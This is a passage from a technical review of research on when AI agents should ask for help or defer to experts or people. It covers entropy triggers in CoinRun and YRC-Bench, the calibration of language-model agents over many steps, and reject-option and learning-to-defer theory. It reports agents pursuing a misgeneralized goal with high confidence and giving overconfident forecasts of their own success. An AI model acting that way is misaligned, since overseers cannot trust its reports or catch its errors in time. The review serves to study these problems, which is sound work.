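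Comparing a trigger with random asking at the same rate shows how much of the benefit comes from when the agent asks, rather than from the help itself. The rates have to match because, with a good helper, a trigger that asks on half of all steps will usually beat one that asks on a tenth. Trinh and colleagues therefore plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked, and compared methods at equal shares.

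A score can contain information and still do worse than random asking. In CoinRun, the requests at the wall seem to reflect a situation that really was unusual, but they came too late to make the best use of the expert. A comparison with never asking couldn't have shown this.

### What the agent's network left out

Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unusual observations directly with Deep SVDD, which learns to pack the training observations into a small sphere and then scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It was barely better than the action-based triggers when applied to the raw game images, but clearly better than those triggers, and about as good as random asking, when applied to the weak agent's internal features. However, the researchers found no correlation between its requests for help and the appearance of the coin. It spread requests through the level,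 as random asking does, which may be why it did well.

To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two on the test levels, which would be impossible in most real uses because nobody has the new environment in advance. Both triggers did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. One used the raw image and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the weak agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy for a trigger that couldn't locate the coin.

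Trinh and colleagues concluded that the weak agent's internal state did not represent the coin. If so, no threshold on the agent's action probabilities or internal features could make it ask for help at the right moment. The second trigger's behaviour supports this, because it did not use the coin's position even though its training would have rewarded doing so. This isn't a direct test, since the features could represent the coin in a form that the trigger did not learn to use.

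Langosco and colleagues had found related evidence earlier. Their agents included a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. However, the agents missed randomly placed coins less often than they would have missed invisible ones, which suggests that the coin had some influence on behaviour, at least in those agents.

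Even if the agent's representation had been complete, its action entropy might have stayed low as it ran past the coin, because an agent that has learned to go right can see the coin and still assign high probability to going right.

Uncertainty about future reward is another possible signal. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) trained agents in small grid worlds to estimate the variance of their future reward and ask for help when it was high. These agents used a limited number of expert calls at least as well as agents that had practised with the expert and been penalised for each call. However, the training and test maps were the same. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates of reward barely responded to the coin, so an estimate of variance learned in the same way might not either.

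Changing the training can remove the problem that the trigger fails to catch. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. This remedy requires the designers to know which feature will change, and later work looks for more general methods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how the choice of training levels can prevent goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained, using more than 100 training pipelines and 250 unfamiliar environments.

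### Nineteen environments

The same four researchers then built a broader benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), which Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. At every step, a rule determines whether a novice agent or an expert acts, so control can also return to the novice. The researchers evaluated more than 2,600 of these rules and compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks.

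In each environment, the novice trained on one version of the task and was tested on another, such as a larger maze, a harder set of levels or objects with new shapes and colours. These changes mostly test whether the novice can still perform the task. For example, the benchmark makes the CoinRun levels harder but doesn't move the coin, which is the change that had exposed the wrong goal. Action entropy should have a better chance of working here than in the earlier study.

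The benchmark also subtracts $\alpha \bar R$ from the reward for each step the expert takes, where $\bar R$ is the average reward per step that the expert earns when it plays alone and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ there is no penalty for help, and at $\alpha = 1$ a novice that always defers ends up with a net reward of about zero. A method's overall result is the area under the curve of its average reward plotted against $\alpha$.

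A designer has to choose a threshold without seeing the expert or the new environment. Danesh and colleagues proposed choosing it through a simulation on the training tasks, in which the fully trained novice stands in for the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy stands in for the novice. The designer keeps the threshold that works best in the simulation. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments. The simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will perform in the new environment, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't imitate that drop in performance.

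Entropy was one of five scores based on the novice's outputs. No method, including entropy, came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Counting first places can understate how well a method did, since one that was always a close second would have none. Danesh and colleagues mostly discuss the five scores as a group, which significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. In the CoinRun study, Deep SVDD had been the better of the two.

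The researchers estimated the best achievable result with an *oracle*, a rule trained with access to the expert and the test environment. Simple triggers came close to it in three environments:

- **DoorKey:** The agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A trigger based on the highest raw action score matched the oracle.
- **LavaGap:** A wrong step into lava is fatal. The closest triggers were one based on the gap between the top two action probabilities and a version of Deep SVDD.
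- **Climber:** Triggers based on the novice's outputs were statistically indistinguishable from the oracle. Danesh and colleagues report that they left difficult but familiar obstacles to the novice and passed new kinds of gap to the expert.

These successes show that a score based on action probabilities can work in a changed environment, at least when a struggling novice is also unsure of its next move. On the robot-arm tasks, however, no trigger came close to the oracle. When the task was to pack pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest oracle scored 0.83, while the best ordinary trigger scored 0.73. In the other four tasks, the oracles scored at least 20.9% to 40.3% higher than the alternatives, depending on the task.

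Better thresholds would not have closed most of these gaps. Choosing among the same candidate rules with full knowledge of the test changed little, except in the games CoinRun and Bossfight. Replacing the candidates with ones trained in the test environment brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments, so a single threshold on a single score was too simple a rule for those tasks.

The oracles also provide evidence on the CoinRun diagnosis. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The difference was small in the grid mazes, where the observations are simple and the novice's features already contain most of the relevant information. A trigger that uses only the agent's internal signals therefore generally seems to lack information that would help it decide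 when to ask.

### Requests to a stronger model

Several studies from 2026 replace the expert with a language model or another stronger AI system. Only some of them compare the trigger with asking at random.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 passes per step, on agents that had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The agents consulted a language model when the total uncertainty score was high. On maps of the same size as in training, consulting the model did not consistently help. An agent trained on 8 × 8 maps earned almost no reward on smaller maps by itself, but with a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, its average reward on 4 × 4 maps rose to 0.95 out of 1.

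In every test on smaller maps, the agent consulted the language model on 100% of steps, so the trigger never chose between asking and not asking. The results therefore show that a large language model can guide an agent that also suggests a move, but not whether the trigger times requests well. They also depended heavily on the helper. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the agent asked just as often but earned at most 0.07. The study had no random baseline, though random asking at a rate of 100% would have been identical to using the trigger.

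*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) used action entropy only during training. When entropy was high, a teacher model that handles both images and text chose the action, and the agent learned to imitate it. In six test environments, the agent asked for help on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps. On a card-matching task, its final reward was a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.007 without guidance and zero for the teacher playing alone. On one navigation task, guidance lowered the reward from 0.945 to 0.688.

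Bonetta and colleagues included a control in which the teacher gave random advice. This never improved on training without guidance, which shows that the content of the advice matters. They didn't test good advice at random times, so the study doesn't show that entropy is a good way to choose when to give advice. They also note that entropy can be high because several actions are equally good, and that it doesn't indicate whether the teacher will be useful.

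In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), small models carried out tasks on a computer and could hand over to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. Using the researchers' score to decide when to hand over gave success rates 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points higher than handing over the same share of tasks at random. About half of the largest gain came from extra monitoring after the handover, which the random baseline lacked. When the researchers shuffled the timing of handovers on the tasks that were handed over most often, success fell from 64.6% to 60.4%, so timing also mattered.

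The researchers' score compared the small model's internal state with states from its own past successes and failures, rather than using entropy. For two of the small models, they also tested scores based on output probabilities, including entropy, and reported the best of these scores in each setting.

| AUROC for failure | Best probability-based score | Distance to past failures and successes |
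|---|---|---|
| Before starting, Nemotron-3 | 0.575 | 0.749 |
| Before starting, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| While working, Nemotron-3 | 0.488 | 0.609 |
| While working, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.540 | 0.575 |

While the agents were working, the probability-based scores did about as well as guessing. The alternative was only moderately better, but handovers based on it still beat random ones. It relied on records of earlier tasks from the same benchmark, so the study doesn't show how it would perform in a new environment.

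Entropy has clearly beaten random choice on a narrower problem. *Precision on Demand* (2026) runs a small language model with rounded weights to save memory traffic, and switches to more precise weights at uncertain steps. When switching was limited to 15% of steps, an entropy trigger caught 78% of the cases where rounding changed the model's preferred next word, compared with 15% for random switching. Small rounding errors mostly change the preferred word when two candidates are nearly tied, which is also when entropy tends to be high. But the environment didn't change, and the model's knowledge was the same at both levels of precision.

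Entropy also worked as a trigger for requesting help in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), where a weaker model called a stronger one at about 8% of steps. With this help, the weaker model had an 87.2% chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, compared with 87.3% for the stronger model. The entropy spikes largely coincided with the steps on which the two models disagreed.

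High entropy doesn't always mean help will be useful. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), the help was brief extra reasoning before a model chose which software function to call. Entropy averaged 0.506 on tasks where the reasoning helped and 0.634 on tasks where it hurt. The best rule for deciding from entropy when to reason reached 64.0% accuracy, no better than reasoning briefly every time, while a perfect rule would have reached 74.0%.

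### Experts who are always available and usually right

In both CoinRun and YRC-Bench, the helpers were programs. Most had trained on the test environment, and those for the robot-arm tasks followed hand-written rules that guaranteed success. They answered instantly, and each answer carried the same penalty, unlike help from people, who can be slow, busy or wrong. The worlds were also small, and tasks could restart after a failure.

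Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, found that researchers had introduced several methods for learning with an expert on call without testing them on imperfect experts. Berthelot and colleagues made the experts worse in controlled ways, by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to their observations. Each method then did best on some kinds of task and failed predictably on others. A trigger for asking for help that works well with a near-perfect expert may therefore lose its advantage with a weaker one.

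*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) gives some idea of how much extra work false alarms create for a human helper. It compares ways of deciding when a person should take over from a real robot that is inserting a block. The intervention rate was 0.26 when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the handover, and 0.06 when a person watched and stepped in as they saw fit. The trigger led to more than four times as much intervention, although it meant the person didn't have to watch all the time.

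Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful theoretical result, under stronger assumptions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, they proved that an agent can learn to act well where some mistakes are permanent, while asking a mentor for help less and less often. One assumption is that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. The CoinRun agent suggests how this transfer could go wrong in practice. If its network doesn't represent the coin, levels with the coin in the middle and levels with it at the end will look alike, and the agent will apply what it learned in one kind to the other without asking.

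## Tests on language-model agents working through many steps

A language-model agent carries out a task in steps. To book a trip, it might search for flights, read the results, compare prices, fill in a form and pay. Each step builds on the text from earlier steps, so an agent that misreads a date during the search may later buy the wrong ticket with high confidence.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that much of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. A flight website may show an outdated price, or a user may forget to name an airport. Entropy only measures how spread out the model's predictions of its next words are, so if the website shows one clear but wrong price, the model will copy it with low entropy. An agent can sometimes reduce this kind of uncertainty by checking a second website, so whether it counts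 as aleatoric or epistemic again depends on what the agent can do.

Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to actions than to answers. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would take 500 generations. Grouping actions by meaning is difficult because two differently worded database queries may return the same records, and the same query may return different records an hour later. Repeating a whole run isn't always possible, since a run that sends an email would send it again.

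As in CoinRun, a warning also has to come in time. An agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong person, so a score that separates failed runs from successful ones only after they finish may have a high AUROC and still be useless as a trigger.

### Why calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated whole

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can fail to forecast whether a task will succeed, even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. In their example, a task has two steps that must both succeed, and a fair coin decides the outcome of each. The agent correctly reports 50% confidence in each step, so the product is always 25%.

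| How the coin decides the steps | Product of confidences | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed on heads | 25% | 50% |
| A separate coin for each step | 25% | 25% |
| First succeeds on heads, second on tails | 25% | 0% |

The product is right only when the steps are independent. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the true chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

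where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The possible error grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time when the steps are independent. It succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall in the same runs, and never if every run fails at exactly one step.

In practice, an early error often makes later errors more likely, so the correlation is positive and the product is too low. Overconfidence makes the product too high. An agent that reports 97% confidence in steps that succeed 95% of the time would forecast a 54% chance that all 20 independent steps succeed, when the actual chance is 36%. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, compounded overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the dependence between steps.

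The counterexample also depends on what counts as a successful step. If a step counted as successful only when the task could still succeed afterwards, the first step in the last row of the table would always count as a failure, because whenever it goes well the second step is bound to fail. The agent's 50% confidence in that first step would no longer be calibrated, and the paradox would disappear. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is working, since it depends on what would happen later. The argument also assumes that an agent can't repair a failed step, though many agents can.

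### Forecasts over as many as 50 steps

Lin and colleagues also measured how well four models forecast their own success. At every step, they asked each model for its confidence in the current action and for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Both measures are stated probabilities rather than entropies, so the results test the agents' own warnings and not the entropy split.

Two of the models answered 300 HotpotQA questions with a search tool and a limit of six steps. The other two worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk, with a limit of 50 steps. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

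| Model and task | Success rate | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. The overconfidence arises partly because runs still going near the step limit mostly fail. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of household task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. The models didn't lower their forecasts enough as the remaining steps ran out.

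An average over all steps can hide this drift. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap rose from −17 points at the first step to +32 at the sixth, so early underconfidence partly cancelled late overconfidence in the average. Rescaling the forecasts with a single correction for all steps cut the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the forecasts were informative by comparing them with a baseline that used only the step number and the fixed step limit. On the household tasks, the baseline was much better at telling successful runs from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's own forecast. For Llama's runs, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Llama tended to give higher forecasts in runs that failed.

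On HotpotQA, by contrast, Qwen2.5-32B's forecast had a slightly higher AUROC than the baseline (0.591 against 0.562), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's HotpotQA runs were so short that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Its forecasts ranked them better but were far too high. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to the step count therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a team would have to measure it on its own system.

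Run length can also make a worthless score look good. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied GPT-5.1's stated confidences across each ALFWorld run and got AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for predicting success. Replacing the confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. (The paper's formula also takes a root that would remove most of this effect, so the reported figures appear to come from the plain product.)

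### Confident first mistakes

ALFWorld comes with a planner that can work out the shortest remaining route to the goal. Lin and colleagues used it to find the first step in each run that moved the agent further from its goal. On average, this step came 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% of the way through for Llama. At that step, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 86% and Llama's was 84%.

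In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later undid the damage, bringing the remaining route back to its length before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to recover. Harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the comparison doesn't show how many runs an early warning would have saved. The results do show that a trigger based on low stated confidence would usually not have fired at the first mistake.

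The same runs test the multiplication rule. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without a backward step, and 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Both predictions were too low, as expected when failures cluster in the same runs.

### Entropy during the work and at the answer

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy itself as a trigger for agents that search the web. Each step's score is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the words or word fragments it writes in that step, including its reasoning. Another model labeled the steps of failed runs by comparing them with successful runs on the same question and marking where they went wrong. Every step of a successful run counted as correct.

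For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for separating wrong steps from right ones was 0.62 while the agent was still working and 0.72 when it gave its final answer. If the scores of right and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, a trigger that flags 10% of right steps would catch about 20% of wrong ones during the work and 32% at the final answer. With this trigger, 88% of runs with 20 correct steps would have at least one false alarm, if false alarms occurred independently.

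Zhang and colleagues attribute entropy's weaker result during the task to how agents explore. An agent looking for a company's founding date could reasonably try its website, a news archive or a business register. If it gives each a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits, even though all three may lead to the answer. By the last step, a good search should have narrowed the possibilities to one answer, so high entropy is then better evidence of a problem. Similarly, in the earlier results on single questions, entropy worked best when only one answer was right.

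Averaging entropy over a whole step may weaken the signal further. If an agent writes 200 words and is uncertain only about one date, the other 199 predictable words will lower the average.

The researchers then used the score to decide when to give the agent advice, which another model wrote using examples of past mistakes. Average accuracy on four sets of web tasks rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for Qwen3-8B. Advice given only at the answer step brought it to 39.1%, and advice given only during the work to 36.6%. These gains depend on the quality of the advice as well as its timing, so they don't measure how well the score identifies when advice is needed. The advice also raised the agent's entropy during the work and lowered it at the answer, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as better exploration followed by firmer conclusions. An overseer who treated every rise in entropy as a warning would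 therefore have mistaken this improvement for a problem.

As with image networks, the thresholds did not carry over between models. During the work, advice became possible at an entropy of 0.31 and certain above 0.41 for Qwen3-8B, but possible at 0.88 and certain above 1.38 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

How entropy changes over time may be more informative than its level at any one step. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked how three uncertainty measures, including entropy, changed while small models reasoned through problems. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in reasoning that led to a right answer. Classifiers trained on these patterns predicted right answers to school mathematics problems with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81, and one reached 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, the results ranged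 from near guessing to 0.80. The models used no tools, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent in a new environment.

### Asking the user or calling a stronger model

As in the baseball example, an agent should ask the user a question if the request is unclear and turn to someone more capable if the task is too hard, but it can't tell which to do from a single score.

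Matsnev had agents rate their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the user's request seemed, from 0 to 1, at each step. Agents had to ask for clarification if they rated incompleteness at 0.5 or more. The method uses self-reported ratings because many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

To test it, Matsnev removed details from half of the requests in two sets of tasks. A shopping request might lose the colour and material of a product, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. Two other prompts asked for a single confidence score and told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The table shows how often each method correctly chose whether to ask, averaged over five models.

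| Prompt | Shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 32% | 58% |
| One score, with earlier scores kept in view | 29% | 63% |
| Separate scores for request and action | 49% | 68% |

About half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked at random would be right about 50% of the time, however often it asked. Separate scores did better than chance on the household tasks but not on shopping. The method looks stronger on the paper's main measure, F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that the agent caught. The method averaged 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on household tasks, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for the simplest prompt, but an agent that asked about every request would score about 0.67.

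Agents that used a single uncertainty score asked questions about complete shopping requests more often than about incomplete ones. This may be because a request for "a shirt under $50" looks normal even when the user wants a particular shirt, while a long list of requirements may match no product and lead the agent to ask a question.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the scores, because the new prompt also described in detail what makes a request incomplete and gave a strict rule for asking. The extra instructions may also reduce task completion. DeepSeek-v3.2 completed 54% of the household tasks with the simplest prompt and 23% with separate scores. Across all models and tasks, the drop was much smaller, from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev suggests that debating whether the request was clear took agents' effort away from the task.

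LEASH, the system described earlier in which a small computer-using model can hand over to Claude Opus 5, deals with tasks that are too hard. It scores the small model's internal state $h$ by

$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h),$$

where each $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from $h$ to the average state in past successes or failures. A high score means that the state looks more like past failures. LEASH checks the score once before the task starts and again after every action. To avoid the build-up of false alarms over long runs, Wang and colleagues set the second threshold using the highest score in each past run instead of the scores of individual steps.

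The table compares the results with those from handing over the same share of tasks at random. Opus 5 completed 72.9% of the tasks when it did all of them itself.

| Small model | Tasks handed over | Small model alone | Random handover | LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% |
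| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% |

For three of the four models, random handover accounts for more than half of the total improvement. The LEASH column also includes the benefit of the extra monitoring. Every three steps, the small model works out what it would do next, and if its internal state resembles past failures, Opus 5 has to reconsider its pending action. In runs with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this happened on 31 tasks. Of these, 64.5% succeeded, compared with 48.4% of the same tasks without monitoring, a difference of five tasks. Wang and colleagues caution that they have not isolated the effect of these interventions.

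Wang and colleagues associate the check before the task starts with ambiguous requests, but LEASH responds to a high score on that check by calling Opus 5, which has no more information than the small model about what the user wants. A combined system would first ask the user for missing details, then escalate if the clarified request still looked too hard. Neither study tests this combination.

### What counts of questions from deployed agents can show

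A company that deploys agents can count how often they stop to ask and how often users interrupt them. These counts show how much work the agents create for people and whether the agents ask more on longer or riskier tasks, but not whether they ask at the right times.

Matsnev's published rates for the shopping tasks with separate scores imply that GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 49 of 79 tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 49 of 91. The request was incomplete in 34 of the 49 tasks where GLM-4.7 asked, but in only 12 of the 49 where GPT-OSS-120B did. The two agents would look similar in a log of their questions. Matsnev could tell them apart by knowing which requests lacked details, and a company usually doesn't know this about its users' requests.

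The number of questions can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgement. It may fall because users learn to write clearer requests, or rise because they start to trust the agent with harder tasks. To estimate how often an agent should have asked but didn't, the company would have to review a random sample of runs in which the agent never asked. Reviewing only the runs with low stated confidence would miss many errors like those in ALFWorld, where the agents were usually confident when they made their first mistake.

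## When a high score should send a case to a person

A score that picks out likely errors isn't enough to decide when to defer to a person, because review takes time and improves the decision only if the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input. Suppose a mistake costs $C$ and a review costs $c$. If the model's top class has probability $p_{\max}(x)$, accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of $C\,(1-p_{\max}(x))$. The system should therefore defer when

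$$1 - p_{\max}(x) > \frac{c}{C} .$$

If a mistake costs as much as five reviews, the ratio of review cost to mistake cost is 0.2, and the system should keep any case whose top class has a probability above 80%. Above that threshold, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

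A hospital that can't put a price on a mistake might instead fix the share of scans that radiologists can read, or the error rate it will tolerate on the rest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all three goals lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by expected loss and deferring those above a threshold, with only the threshold differing between them.

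Entropy ranks cases in the same order as the chance of error when there are two classes, but it may not when there are more. A prediction split evenly between two diagnoses has an entropy of 1 bit and a 50% chance of error. A prediction that gives one diagnosis 60% and four others 10% each has an entropy of 1.77 bits but only a 40% chance of error. An entropy trigger would send the 60% case to a person before the evenly split case, although the evenly split case is more likely to be wrong.

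Chow's rule decides whether to send a case to a person based on the total probability of error, whether the error comes from noise or ignorance, so it doesn't require separating the entropy into those two parts. It also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

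Unfamiliar inputs cause a more serious problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a system that should decline both likely errors and unfamiliar inputs:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1-p_{\max}(x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}} .$$

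Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for declining a familiar input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one. The second term can justify a review even when the classifier is certain.

Suppose 89% of the pictures with certain features show aeroplanes, 10% show cats and 1% show dogs. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs splits the probability between those two classes, so it gives "cat" 91% when the true probability is 10%. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some problems with an unknown class, no fixed confidence threshold matches the best rule. Their rule needs the ratio in its second term, which may not be known in advance.

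### Comparing the model with the person

Chow's fixed review cost assumes the reviewer is equally useful on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result *learning to defer*. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer these cases itself despite its uncertainty. If the model is right on 55% of such cases and the doctor on 45%, sending 100 of them to the doctor adds ten errors.

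Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If a review costs as much as a fraction $c$ of an error, the condition becomes

$$P(\text{person right}\mid x) - P(\text{model right}\mid x) > c .$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues derived this version for a small model that can call a larger one, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). They also showed that the small model's own confidence is enough if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the reviewer. This happens, for example, when the reviewer is equally accurate on every case.

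Sending low-confidence cases to a person can fail when the reviewer is a specialist, because some of those cases may fall outside the specialty. It can also fail when labels are partly random, because the reviewer does no better on those cases than the model. If the data change, the model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) addresses the first two problems by weighting the possible labels by the expert's expected loss, so ambiguity counts towards deferral mainly where the expert handles it better than the model.

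Dividing cases between a model and an expert can also change what the model should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe a dataset with two groups, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the model can only draw a straight boundary. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and may fail to separate the classes in either. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

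Training such a rule requires records of both the expert's answers and the correct ones. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) presents a method that needs up to 91.3% fewer labels from each expert. It finds the labels that remain plausible for an image, then chooses the expert who is best at telling them apart. Neither approach helps with a new kind of case that has no such records.

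### Which score fits which reviewer

The comparison with a person also shows how the parts of the entropy split are useful. Under log loss, the expected benefit of a review is the entropy that the reviewer's knowledge would remove. The table applies this to the earlier coin, which could have any bias.

| What the reviewer knows | Expected benefit | For the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome itself | Total score, $H(Y)$ | 1 bit |
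| The true odds, but not the outcome | Epistemic score, $I(Y;\theta)$ | 0.28 bits |
| A relevant fact $z$ that the model lacks | $I(Y;z)$ | Depends on the fact |
| Nothing beyond what the model knows | Zero | 0 bits |

A radiologist who can recognise a tumour by sight is close to the case in the top row, so the hospital should use the total score, including its aleatoric part. The epistemic score suits an expert who knows how often a certain kind of spot is a tumour but can't tell which ones are. These values are only as accurate as the model's beliefs.

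A high aleatoric score is therefore a poor reason to withhold a case from human review. It often means that the model's inputs leave something out. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists missing features among the reasons more training data may not make a model more accurate. In the earlier example of two scanners, the model ignored the scanner and was right about 82% of the scans with a bright spot. An epistemic trigger would flag none of these scans. A radiologist who knows which scanner took the image can be right 90% of the time, so having the radiologist review 100 of them prevents about eight errors.

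A person can also gather new information. The doctor in the melanoma example can order further tests, which may resolve a case that studying the original image would not. If nobody can learn more, a review won't improve accuracy, though an organisation may still want an accountable person to make a contested decision.

### Where the epistemic score chose better

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested a task that suits the epistemic score unusually well. Companies use language models as judges to grade large numbers of outputs, and pay experts to label a few. In Lail's study, the judge had to predict how a pool of annotators would divide over each item. More labels help only where the judge is wrong about the split. If the annotators are split 50/50 and the judge predicts 50/50, there is no error for labels to correct.

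The method treats the judge's prediction as a small number of labels. If the judge predicts a 50/30/20 split and its prediction is worth five labels, the belief starts with counts of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Real labels add to these counts. The total score depends only on the resulting proportions, while the epistemic score also falls as the counts grow.

Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The method received between zero and ten labels for each pair, and each rule then selected 10% of the pairs for more labels. The table gives the total error removed, where error is the distance between the estimated and actual label splits.

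| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic score | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest estimated value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 |

Choosing cases by the epistemic score removed 83% more error than choosing them by the entropy of the judge's prediction, which did no better than choosing at random. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.7 to 11.9 units. But Lail had planned to use the estimated value of another label for the main comparison, and that measure's advantage of 4.5 units was inconclusive (interval −2.2 to 9.4). The epistemic score's advantage was also inconclusive at budgets below 10%.

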